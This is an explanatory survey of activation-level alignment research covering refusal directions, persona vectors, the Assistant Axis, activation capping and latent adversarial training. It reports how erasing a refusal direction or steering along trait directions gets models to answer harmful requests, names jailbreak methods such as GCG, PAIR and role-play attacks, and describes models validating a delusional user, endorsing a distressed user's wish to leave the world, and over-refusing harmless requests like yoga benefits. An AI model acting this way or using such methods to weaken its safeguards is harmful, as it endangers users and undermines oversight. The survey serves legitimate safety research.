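# Aligning language models through their latent representations: personality directions and latent adversarial training

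## Hidden activations, personality traits and measures of safety

Large language models produce text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer those requests anyway. Most safety training works on the text a model produces, while other methods work on the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer.

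Activation steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs, for instance to make its answers more or less agreeable. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations during training to provoke bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave correctly despite the perturbation. LAT normally needs thousands of harmful requests to train on. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with 66 short statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care". A largely overlapping group developed the method further in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026). Both groups call the method Latent Personality Alignment (LPA).

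### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current chat models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Most of the experiments use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in which this vector has about four thousand entries. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

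Each layer makes two additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write them as follows, where $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$:

$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

The attention block (Attn) mainly moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can include context from nearby words that shows whether the sentence is about rivers or money. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately, and much of the model's factual recall seems to happen there. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

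The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is also called a latent or hidden representation, hence the "latent" in LAT. Layers only add to the residual stream, so an activation equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far, ignoring some rescaling between layers. Anything an experimenter adds partway through the layers therefore stays in the stream for later layers to use, and attention can pass it on to later tokens. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene.

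### Concepts as directions

Single entries of an activation are often hard to interpret, because one entry may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers instead look for directions in the space of activations. Barez and colleagues use the term "linear representation hypothesis" for the idea that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in this space. How far an activation extends along that direction would then measure how strongly the concept is present.

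The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference of two means. An experimenter collects activations from texts that show the concept and from texts that do not, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two cheerful sentences give the activations (4, 3) and (6, 5), and two gloomy ones give (1, 1) and (3, −1). The means are (5, 4) and (2, 0), and their difference is r = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the unit vector in the same direction is (0.6, 0.8).

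A new sentence has the activation (4, 2). Its projection on the cheerfulness direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0. The gloomy mean has a projection of 1.2 and the cheerful mean 6.2, so the new sentence is slightly closer to the cheerful mean. The experimenter can add r to the activation, which gives (7, 6) and raises the projection to 9.0. The experimenter can also erase the direction by subtracting 4.0 × (0.6, 0.8) from the original activation. This leaves (1.6, −1.2), which has a projection of zero but is otherwise unchanged.

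Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The cosine between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, and the cosine between (3, 4) and (4, −3) is 0. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine close to 0, so a cosine of 0.5 there indicates considerable overlap, even though the angle is 60 degrees.

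A difference of means picks up everything that separates the two sets of texts, so if the cheerful sentences also happened to be shorter, the direction would partly encode length. The linear representation hypothesis also holds only in some cases. Barez and colleagues list representations that no single line captures, including curved structures and features spread over several interacting subspaces, and they treat linearity as a useful approximation. Researchers nevertheless use differences of means to look for trait directions, along which a model expresses a personality trait more or less strongly.

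### The refusal direction

The best-known direction in safety research concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They computed one such candidate direction for every layer and each token position between the instruction and the answer, then kept the one that worked best on a separate validation set.

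They tested the direction in both ways shown in the example above. When they erased it from all activations, the models stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful instructions and gave unsafe answers. When they added it on 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Later work has complicated the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. On the model Gemma-2-9B, the typical cosine between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless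 requests rising together. Erasing a direction had a more specific effect. Without the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were ambiguous, incomplete or beyond their abilities.

There is also evidence that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) locates the harmfulness signal mainly at the end of the user's instruction and the refusal signal at the tokens that follow. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the harmfulness signal stays intact. The same summary describes work that found cones containing infinitely many directions, each of which could control refusal. A model may therefore have several "refusal directions", and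 the term is best taken to mean any direction that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers and that can be used to control refusal.

### Why researchers look beneath the output

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it, which adjusts its weights through further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. A LoRA adapter reduces the computing resources this takes by freezing the original weights and training only pairs of small matrices. The model adds the product of each pair to the frozen weights.

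Two papers on LAT start from the view that fine-tuning of this kind suppresses harmful capabilities without removing them. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) points out that standard fine-tuning directly supervises only behaviour, so the knowledge behind a harmful answer may survive even when the model no longer gives that answer. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) explains in the same way why jailbreaks keep working.

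Both papers rely on the image of a "wrapper" from *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023). Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It typically added a thin wrapper on top of them, which made them look changed. Further fine-tuning on a task where a hidden capability was useful brought it back within a few gradient steps (small updates to the weights).

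These were controlled tasks, and a chat model's knowledge of, say, explosives is messier, but there is evidence from chat models too. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which other researchers revived dormant harmful behaviour by deleting some of a model's weights or by fine-tuning it on a few examples. In the refusal-direction experiment, the harmful answers that appeared after the erasure must have drawn on knowledge the model already had, because erasing a direction teaches a model nothing. By contrast, Barez and colleagues report on models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had filtered material on biological threats out of the original training data. These models resisted attempts to restore the capability, even after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of such material. Knowledge that a model never acquired is evidently much harder to bring out than knowledge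 hidden under a wrapper.

The other reason for working on activations is that there are far too many possible prompts to search. Ordinary adversarial training collects prompts that break a model and trains against them, so it protects best against attacks that developers thought of. Activations are more compressed and more abstract than text, and Casper and colleagues hypothesise that a failure that is hard to trigger with a prompt may be easier to trigger by perturbing an activation. Training on perturbed activations may therefore cover failures nobody has found yet. However, some of these activations correspond to no prompt that anyone could type, so some of the training may go into states that never occur in use. We cannot tell from the suppression argument alone whether LAT removes a capability or only suppresses it more thoroughly, so this has to be tested experimentally.

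### Personality traits and questionnaire items

The personality statements in LPA come from psychology, where the most widely used description of human personality is the Big Five. Its dimensions are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which psychologists often call by its opposite, emotional stability. The scheme grew out of the study of vocabulary. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert extracted nearly 18,000 English words for personal characteristics, and later researchers used statistics to find which descriptions tend to go together. The number five is disputed because studies in other languages found a sixth dimension, honesty–humility.

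Psychologists measure the dimensions with questionnaires. The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of short first-person statements for use in questionnaires. Merzouk and colleagues count 3,767 items. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) uses a 300-item questionnaire from this pool, with 60 items for each dimension. A typical item for conscientiousness is "I get chores done right away". The respondent rates it from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Some items count in reverse, so a high rating for "I break rules" lowers the conscientiousness score.

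A language model can fill in the same questionnaire, and Fitz and colleagues call the result a "synthetic personality". In a model, a "trait" is how readily it produces a certain kind of text, such as cooperative, careless or flattering text. The word does not imply inner experience. A model that outputs "I agree" after "I often feel blue" has produced a likely continuation of the text, which does not show that it feels anything. Researchers also use the word for tendencies outside the Big Five, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making things up.

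A questionnaire score also does not guarantee the matching behaviour. Merzouk and colleagues, reviewing earlier studies, note that a model's scores shift with the wording and order of the questions and with the conversation so far, and that self-reported traits often fail to predict what the model does. A model that learns to reject "I insult people" seems to have learned only to reject that sentence, so any effect on its answers to harmful requests needs to be measured separately.

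### Measures of safety and usefulness

The most common safety measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Lower is better. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for N test prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ that aim at a harmful behaviour y:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

Here f(x) is the model's answer and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. HarmBench is a collection of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text alone and 110 involving images, with a fixed testing procedure. It sets the length of answer a model can produce at 512 tokens, because under older scoring methods the length researchers chose could change the ASR by up to 30%.

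A tester can put the harmful request to the model directly or use a jailbreak method. Five methods recur in the experiments on LAT and LPA:

- **GCG** (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the target model's own gradients to optimise a string of tokens that accompanies the request.
- **AutoPrompt** is an earlier text search that also follows gradients.
- **AutoDAN** evolves handwritten jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm.
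- **PAIR** uses a second language model to revise the prompt over several rounds.
- **TAP** also uses an attacking model, but explores many revisions in a branching tree.

A model's measured safety can vary widely with the attack method. In the HarmBench tests, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers to 0.8% of direct requests and to 32.5% under GCG. Mazeika and colleagues trained another model, R2D2, to withstand GCG. It gave harmful answers to 5.5% of requests under GCG, but to 48.0% under PAIR and 60.8% under TAP. A low rate under one attack is therefore weak evidence of safety under others, especially when the model was trained against that attack.

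The judgement of what counts as success varies too. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that many researchers counted any answer without a refusal as a successful attack, even when it was vague or incoherent. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden prompts and a grader that scores each answer between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

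On StrongREJECT, a refusal scores 0, and an answer rated 0.5 for specificity and 1 for convincingness scores 0.75. Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers. Searching for refusal phrases overrated the attacks by 0.48 on average on the 0-to-1 scale, while the StrongREJECT grader and the HarmBench classifier were both off by about 0.01. Sheshadri and colleagues scored their main jailbreak tests with StrongREJECT, whereas Merzouk and colleagues used HarmBench's evaluator, so their success rates can't be compared exactly.

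Researchers also measure utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks, because a model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero but be useless. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, with four options each, so guessing yields about 25%. GSM8K has school-level maths word problems that take several steps to solve. Both are easy for the best current models, but scores on them still fall when small models are damaged. Le and colleagues measured 63% on MMLU and 75% on GSM8K for Llama-3-8B-Instruct before they trained it further, and a fall from those levels would show how much a defence had reduced the model's utility.

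Neither test contains sensitive questions, so a model could refuse everything that sounds remotely dangerous and still get full marks on both. OR-Bench measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. Merzouk and colleagues used its hard subset, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, which contains 1,000 harmless prompts on topics such as violence, privacy and self-harm, selected because widely used models tend to refuse them. A second language model sorts the answers into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which decline the question but offer something else. Both kinds of refusal count against the model. The unmodified Qwen3-8B, the main model in their experiments, already refused 53% of these prompts, so 53% is the baseline for judging any defence built on it.

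## Finding a personality direction and steering along it

The cheerfulness direction in the earlier example came from four sentences. To find a personality direction in a real model, researchers need many texts that show a trait and many that show its opposite, and the two sets should differ in as little else as possible. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this by having language models write the texts. They called the resulting trait directions "persona vectors".

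### Extracting a trait direction

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training chat models, Lambert (2026) sets out the procedure, which starts with the name of a trait and a short description of it. A strong language model uses the description to write pairs of system prompts, which are standing instructions given before a conversation. Each pair has one prompt that calls for the trait and one that calls for its opposite. For impoliteness, the first might instruct a model to be harsh and the second to stay respectful even when it disagrees.

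The experimenter also needs questions that can bring out the trait without asking for it. The model under study answers every question under both kinds of prompt. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran the procedure on 240 traits, with five pairs of prompts and 240 questions, giving 2,400 answers per trait.

Models do not always follow their system prompts, so another language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expresses the trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, kept only coherent answers that expressed the intended persona. They consider this filter necessary because the two sets may otherwise hardly differ in the trait. Lu and colleagues kept a trait only if at least ten matched pairs had scores 50 or more points apart.

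For each remaining answer, the experimenter records every token's activation at a chosen layer ℓ and averages these activations into one vector. The trait direction $v_\ell$ is the difference between the two sets' mean vectors, as in the cheerfulness example. Both sets contain answers to the same questions, so the subtraction cancels most of what the activations encode about the subject matter.

The procedure fails for some traits, for instance when a model will not produce the required answers, but the model may still have a direction for the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of openly available models, reports that experimenters can sometimes recover the direction by extracting it from a related fine-tuned model and transferring it to the original.

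### The steering formula

To steer a model, the experimenter adds a multiple of the trait direction to the residual stream at layer ℓ each time the model processes a token:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha\, v_\ell$$

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. Lambert illustrates this with a direction for "evil". At α = 0.5 the model's advice becomes slightly less ethical, at 1.5 the advice includes manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 the model produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

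Nobody has established how large α can usefully be. Lambert mentions research in which the effect weakened again at high strengths, and strong steering can also damage the text. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted a direction for hallucination (making things up) from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. At the highest strength they tested, the coherence of the model's answers fell to 40%.

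The same α can be a strong push in one model and a weak one in another, because both trait directions and activations vary in length. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore rescale the direction to length 1 and multiply it by the average length μ of the activations at that layer:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

The strength c is a fraction of the average activation length, so it can be compared between models. If activations have an average length of 50, then c = 0.1 adds a vector of length 5, whatever the original length of v.

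Experimenters usually choose the layer by trial and error. They steer at different layers and keep the one with the strongest effect, which tends to be in the middle of the model or somewhat later. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, Tang and colleagues used layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination. They found no published choice for the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, so they used layers at the same relative depth, 34 and 27, and acknowledge that others might have worked better.

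Researchers can also combine directions. Lambert describes how Xiachong Feng and colleagues extracted ten directions, one for each end of each Big Five dimension. For nine of the ten, the measured personality score changed almost in proportion to α. Adding the directions for "outgoing" and "inventive" together raised the extraversion score by 1.13 but the openness score by only 0.20.

Lambert compares the directions to knobs and sliders. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* rejects the slider comparison in favour of a map, and reports that pairs of steerable traits can interfere destructively. Steering also has unintended effects on other behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), steering one behaviour changed the other in between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs, and the affected behaviours can include refusal of harmful requests.

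### Monitoring and steering during fine-tuning

A trait direction is useful even without steering. The projection of the activation at the prompt's last token onto the direction predicts how strongly the answer will express the trait, so developers can detect a problem before the model starts answering. They can also screen training data by measuring how much each example's activations differ from the original model's along the direction. Examples with a large difference are likely to change the model's personality.

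In preventative steering, the developer adds the direction of the *unwanted* trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning. Suppose a model's answers have an average projection of 2 on a sycophancy direction, and fitting the training texts requires a projection of 6. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to raise the projection by 4. If the developer adds the 4 by steering instead, the weights don't need to change to raise the projection. After training, the developer removes the added vector, and the projection should fall back to 2.

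Even with preventative steering, the weights learn much of the trait. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on texts full of sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, fine-tuning raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest preventative steering, sycophancy still reached 28% in Llama-3.1-8B, 60% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76% in Qwen2.5-14B, while hallucination stayed at 70–95%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

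The method is attractive because it does little damage to a model's general abilities. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points as the steering strength changed, and the answers stayed coherent. However, steering also changed how often the models refused harmful requests, which MMLU does not measure.

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the directions while the models ran, which reduced trait expression to below 6%. They used the original models, which had not been trained on the sycophantic or hallucinated texts, so the comparison does not show which method works better.

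### The Assistant Axis

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model can continue a passage in the voice of almost any character. Further training teaches it to answer as one character, a helpful and harmless AI assistant. Lu and colleagues investigated where this "Assistant" lies among all the characters a model can play, using the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

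The researchers listed 275 roles, including gamers, oracles and hive minds, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model played the role fully, played it partially while still identifying as an AI, or did not play it. The researchers averaged the activations for full and partial role-play separately, so one role could produce two vectors. This produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model. For the default Assistant, they collected another 1,200 answers to the same questions, using neutral system prompts or none.

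They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the role vectors. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are called components. Four components covered 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These are small numbers for spaces with thousands of dimensions, but roles are only one of the things activations encode. In nearly 19,000 answers from ordinary chats, the same components accounted for 19 to 34% of the total variation.

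The first component looked much the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the evaluators' end. On the next nine components, it was at least 0.27 from either end. The later components differed more between models and were harder to interpret.

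The results for the 240 traits were similar. Their first component ran roughly from conscientious, calm and methodical to impulsive and flippant, though in Llama it was closer to agreeable versus antagonistic. Conscientiousness and agreeableness are two of the Big Five dimensions, so the main difference between personalities in these models partly matches the dimensions psychologists use to describe people.

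Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the fully played roles:

$$v_{\text{axis}} = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

This vector had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component at the middle layer of each model. The researchers preferred it to the component because PCA does not guarantee that the first component will mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of their three models, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest.

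Steering along the axis changed how readily the models took on other identities. Without steering, Qwen still gave its name as Qwen when told to act as a debugger. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma took on non-human identities more often than human ones, while Llama took on both about equally often. Very strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

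Lu and colleagues also tested steering against jailbreaks that assign the model a harmful role, using 1,100 combinations of such a role and a harmful question. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers in 65.3 to 88.5% of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% when they received the questions without the roles. Steering towards the Assistant reduced the rate significantly. The models usually still answered, but with something harmless. In the role of an eco-extremist, for example, Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of vandalism. The redirection was less complete when Qwen, in the role of a human trafficker choosing targets, gave generic recruitment advice that still mentioned identifying people who may be vulnerable.

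The axis seems to exist before chat training. Lu and colleagues took the axes from chat models and used them to steer two base models, which have had no chat training, as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. When the phrase called for a self-description, steering produced more agreeable traits, such as friendly and kind. The researchers also ran the base version of Gemma on role-play answers written by the chat version, then repeated the PCA on the base model's representations. The first component had a cosine of 0.93 with the chat model's first component. Because the base model did not write these answers, this shows only that it represents the characters in nearly the same way when it processes them. Chat training apparently built the Assistant largely out of helpful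 human characters that the model could already represent.

### Drift during conversations

Lu and colleagues tracked models' projections on the axis over longer conversations, with three other language models taking turns playing the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with each tracked model on each of four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and the philosophy of AI.

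The models stayed close to the Assistant in coding conversations and mostly did so in writing conversations. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of the model's own nature. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept a model near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures moved it away, as did demands that it describe its inner experience or write in a particular author's voice.

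The model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message, whose content explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell. The message explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the answer had moved from the previous one. Lambert describes the gradual change as a slow drift that accumulates turn by turn, but much of it may come from the user's messages becoming more intense.

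A shift along the personality direction can also reverse. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing an information broker involved in insider trading and answered several unethical requests. After some ordinary requests for explanations, its projection returned to the normal range. When next asked how to obtain a fake passport, it refused in half of the runs.

The further a model is from the Assistant, the more likely it is to give harmful answers, but distance alone does not determine them. The researchers opened 2,750 conversations with different combinations of roles and innocent questions, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The projection in the first turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers in the second. First-turn answers close to the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. The angel and demon roles were about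 equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

In one serious case, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. Lu and colleagues call for a study with human participants because simulated users may behave differently from real ones.

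### Activation capping

Constant steering towards the Assistant would affect every answer, including the great majority that need no correction. Activation capping intervenes only when the projection on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation h on the axis, and v has length 1. In this case, the "cap" is a floor on the projection. Suppose the floor is 5. If an activation has a projection of 2, the bracket equals min(2 − 5, 0) = −3. Subtracting −3 times v adds 3 times v, so the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 7, the bracket equals min(7 − 5, 0) = 0, and the activation doesn't change. Ordinary steering with a strength of 3 would have raised the second projection too, from 7 to 10.

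The cheerfulness direction (0.6, 0.8) can serve as the axis in an example. The activation (2, 1) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Adding 3 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (3.8, 3.4), which raises the projection to 5 and leaves the part of the activation at right angles to the direction unchanged. The formula requires v to have length 1. With a vector twice as long, it would raise an inner product ⟨h, v⟩ of 2 to 14, overshooting the floor.

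Capping a single layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped several neighbouring layers at once. The best settings covered layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. To set the floor, they tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of all the answers from the role experiments. The 25th gave the best balance between safety and performance. It was also close to the average projection of ordinary Assistant answers, so the cap holds a model at about its usual position.

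With these settings, harmful answers to the role-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. The attacks had originally succeeded 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly 26 to 35% of them successful.

The researchers checked the models' usefulness on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for general knowledge, GSM8K for maths and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. They included EQ-Bench because they suspected capping might weaken a model's "soft skills". They found no overall loss, and some settings slightly improved a few scores.

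They also replayed the worrying conversations with the same user messages and capping applied. Qwen hedged its claims about AI consciousness, and Llama recognised the signs of emotional distress and suggested contact with other people. In the insider-trading conversation, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or offered legal alternatives.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Lu and colleagues compared many combinations of layers and thresholds on the jailbreaks and benchmarks, then reported the scores of the best combination. The replayed conversations were the only separate check. All the jailbreaks relied on role-play, which is what the axis measures, so the 60% figure is weak evidence about attacks such as GCG that optimise a string of tokens. The tests also left out the most capable models of the time and models that reason at length before answering.

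### Trait directions during pretraining

The experiments with base models showed that parts of the Assistant Axis exist before chat training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for when trait directions first appear. They searched for directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in 17 of the copies of OLMo-3-7B that its developers released from different stages of pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text.

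A base model is not trained to follow system prompts, so they changed the first step of the extraction. They described a character called Alex as either malicious or harmless, and had the model continue a story about what Alex would do after finding a neighbour's wallet. The judge filter, averages and subtraction stayed the same.

Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist even earlier, but the method cannot find them until the model writes coherent text. The direction for evil reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining.

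Directions from these early copies also steered the finished chat model, even though the earliest ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the directions at the end of pretraining. The directions kept changing, especially early on, but enough of each one remained to affect the same trait.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how strongly the directions could steer OLMo-3 after each of its three stages of chat training. The first stage, imitation of example answers, weakened only the impoliteness direction's effect. The evil and sycophancy directions lost strength mainly in the second stage, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning, made little further difference. None of the stages erased the directions. This fits the "wrapper" account of fine-tuning, in which training changes how readily a model shows a behaviour but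 leaves the underlying capability in place.

The result held only partly in a second model, Apertus-8B. Directions from its earliest available copy, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, also worked, except those for evil. Directions for evil had almost no effect on the finished chat model when they came from copies trained on fewer than 13 trillion tokens.

The way researchers elicit a trait matters less than one might expect. The team derived directions for evil from character descriptions, dialogues and stories, then tested each direction on all three kinds of text. Eight of the nine combinations had a statistically significant effect, though the average gains were modest, at 10 to 13 points on the judge's 100-point scale.

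### Differences between languages

Lu and colleagues built and calibrated the Assistant Axis entirely in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the extraction in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions.

The cosine between the English axis and those of the other languages averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Random variation explains only a little of the difference between axes, since two separate extractions in the same language had a cosine of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili.

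The axis was generally closer to the English one in languages with more text on the web. The average cosine was 0.846 for the languages with the most web pages and 0.577 for those with the fewest. Chinese was an exception, with a cosine of only 0.621 despite its large share of the web. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the model's Chinese persona may include an element of rule-following that the English one lacks, but they could not test this because they had no access to the training data.

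The languages differed more seriously in where the model's ordinary answers fell on the English axis. Yoo and colleagues found that the English answers were, on average, above the floor set by the English capping thresholds, but answers in all 30 other languages were below it. The gap was widest in the languages with the least text on the web. An English cap would therefore alter ordinary answers in these 30 languages, although it is meant to act only when a model leaves its usual persona. Yoo and colleagues did not run the capped model in other languages, so the effect on answer quality is unknown.

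The direction transferred better than the threshold. In nine languages, the team combined harmful requests with a jailbreak that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. Without steering, the model gave clear harmful assistance in 51.1% of cases. Strong steering towards the Assistant lowered this to 22.9%, and at that strength the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. When the team steered away from the Assistant, a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful assistance than the English one, a small but statistically significant difference.

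The translations came from a language model, and no native speakers checked them. The judges were also language models, which may be less accurate in Swahili or Burmese than in English. Even so, a developer using capping in several languages would be wise to measure the model's ordinary range in each language and set the floor accordingly.

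## How steering toward a desirable trait can weaken refusal

Adding a trait direction to an activation also moves the activation along every other direction that is not at right angles to the trait direction. If the refusal direction is one of them, a developer who steers a model to be more agreeable or more orderly may also change how readily it answers harmful requests. Several groups measured this effect in 2026, and in some models it was large.

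### Trait–refusal alignment

Let r be a refusal direction and v a trait direction, both of length 1. Adding α times v to an activation h changes the projection on r by

$$\langle h + \alpha v,\, r\rangle - \langle h,\, r\rangle = \alpha\,\langle v, r\rangle = \alpha\cos(v, r)$$

With a cosine of −0.3 and a strength of 4, the projection changes by 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2. Suppose a model refuses whenever the projection is above 3. A request with a projection of 5 drops to 3.8 and is still refused, while one with a projection of 4 drops to 2.8 and is answered. A vector for kindness lowers the projection as much as a vector for recklessness if both have the same cosine with r. Real models have no such sharp threshold, and later layers process the result nonlinearly, so the formula is only a first approximation.

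In Llama-3.1-8B, most Big Five directions point slightly away from the refusal direction. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured "trait refusal alignment", the cosine between each trait direction and the refusal direction, at 17 layers. It averaged −0.16 for conscientiousness, −0.11 for agreeableness, −0.09 for openness and −0.03 for extraversion. Neuroticism was the only trait with a positive average, at 0.08.

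These cosines are small, but the researchers steered at eight layers in a row, and what they added to the residual stream at each layer carries forward to later ones. The cosines add up to −1.36 for conscientiousness and −1.29 for agreeableness. If the layers in between changed nothing, steering toward both traits at strength 1 would lower the refusal projection by roughly 2.6.

### The prosocial persona paradox

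Li, Yang and colleagues gave models 25 personas based on the Big Five. Ten raised or lowered a single trait, ten combined several traits, four represented the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and one was neutral. They applied each persona in up to three ways: with a description of about 50 words in the system prompt, with a description and five harmless example exchanges, or through steering. To steer the models, they extracted a direction for each trait from 200 pairs of sentences and added the directions together for personas with several traits.

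They then gave four standard chat models about 380 harmful requests from eight domains, including medicine, cybersecurity and violence. A classifier, Llama Guard 3, labelled the answers safe or unsafe. The experiment covered 5,568 judged conditions, with each combination of model, persona, method, domain and run counted separately.

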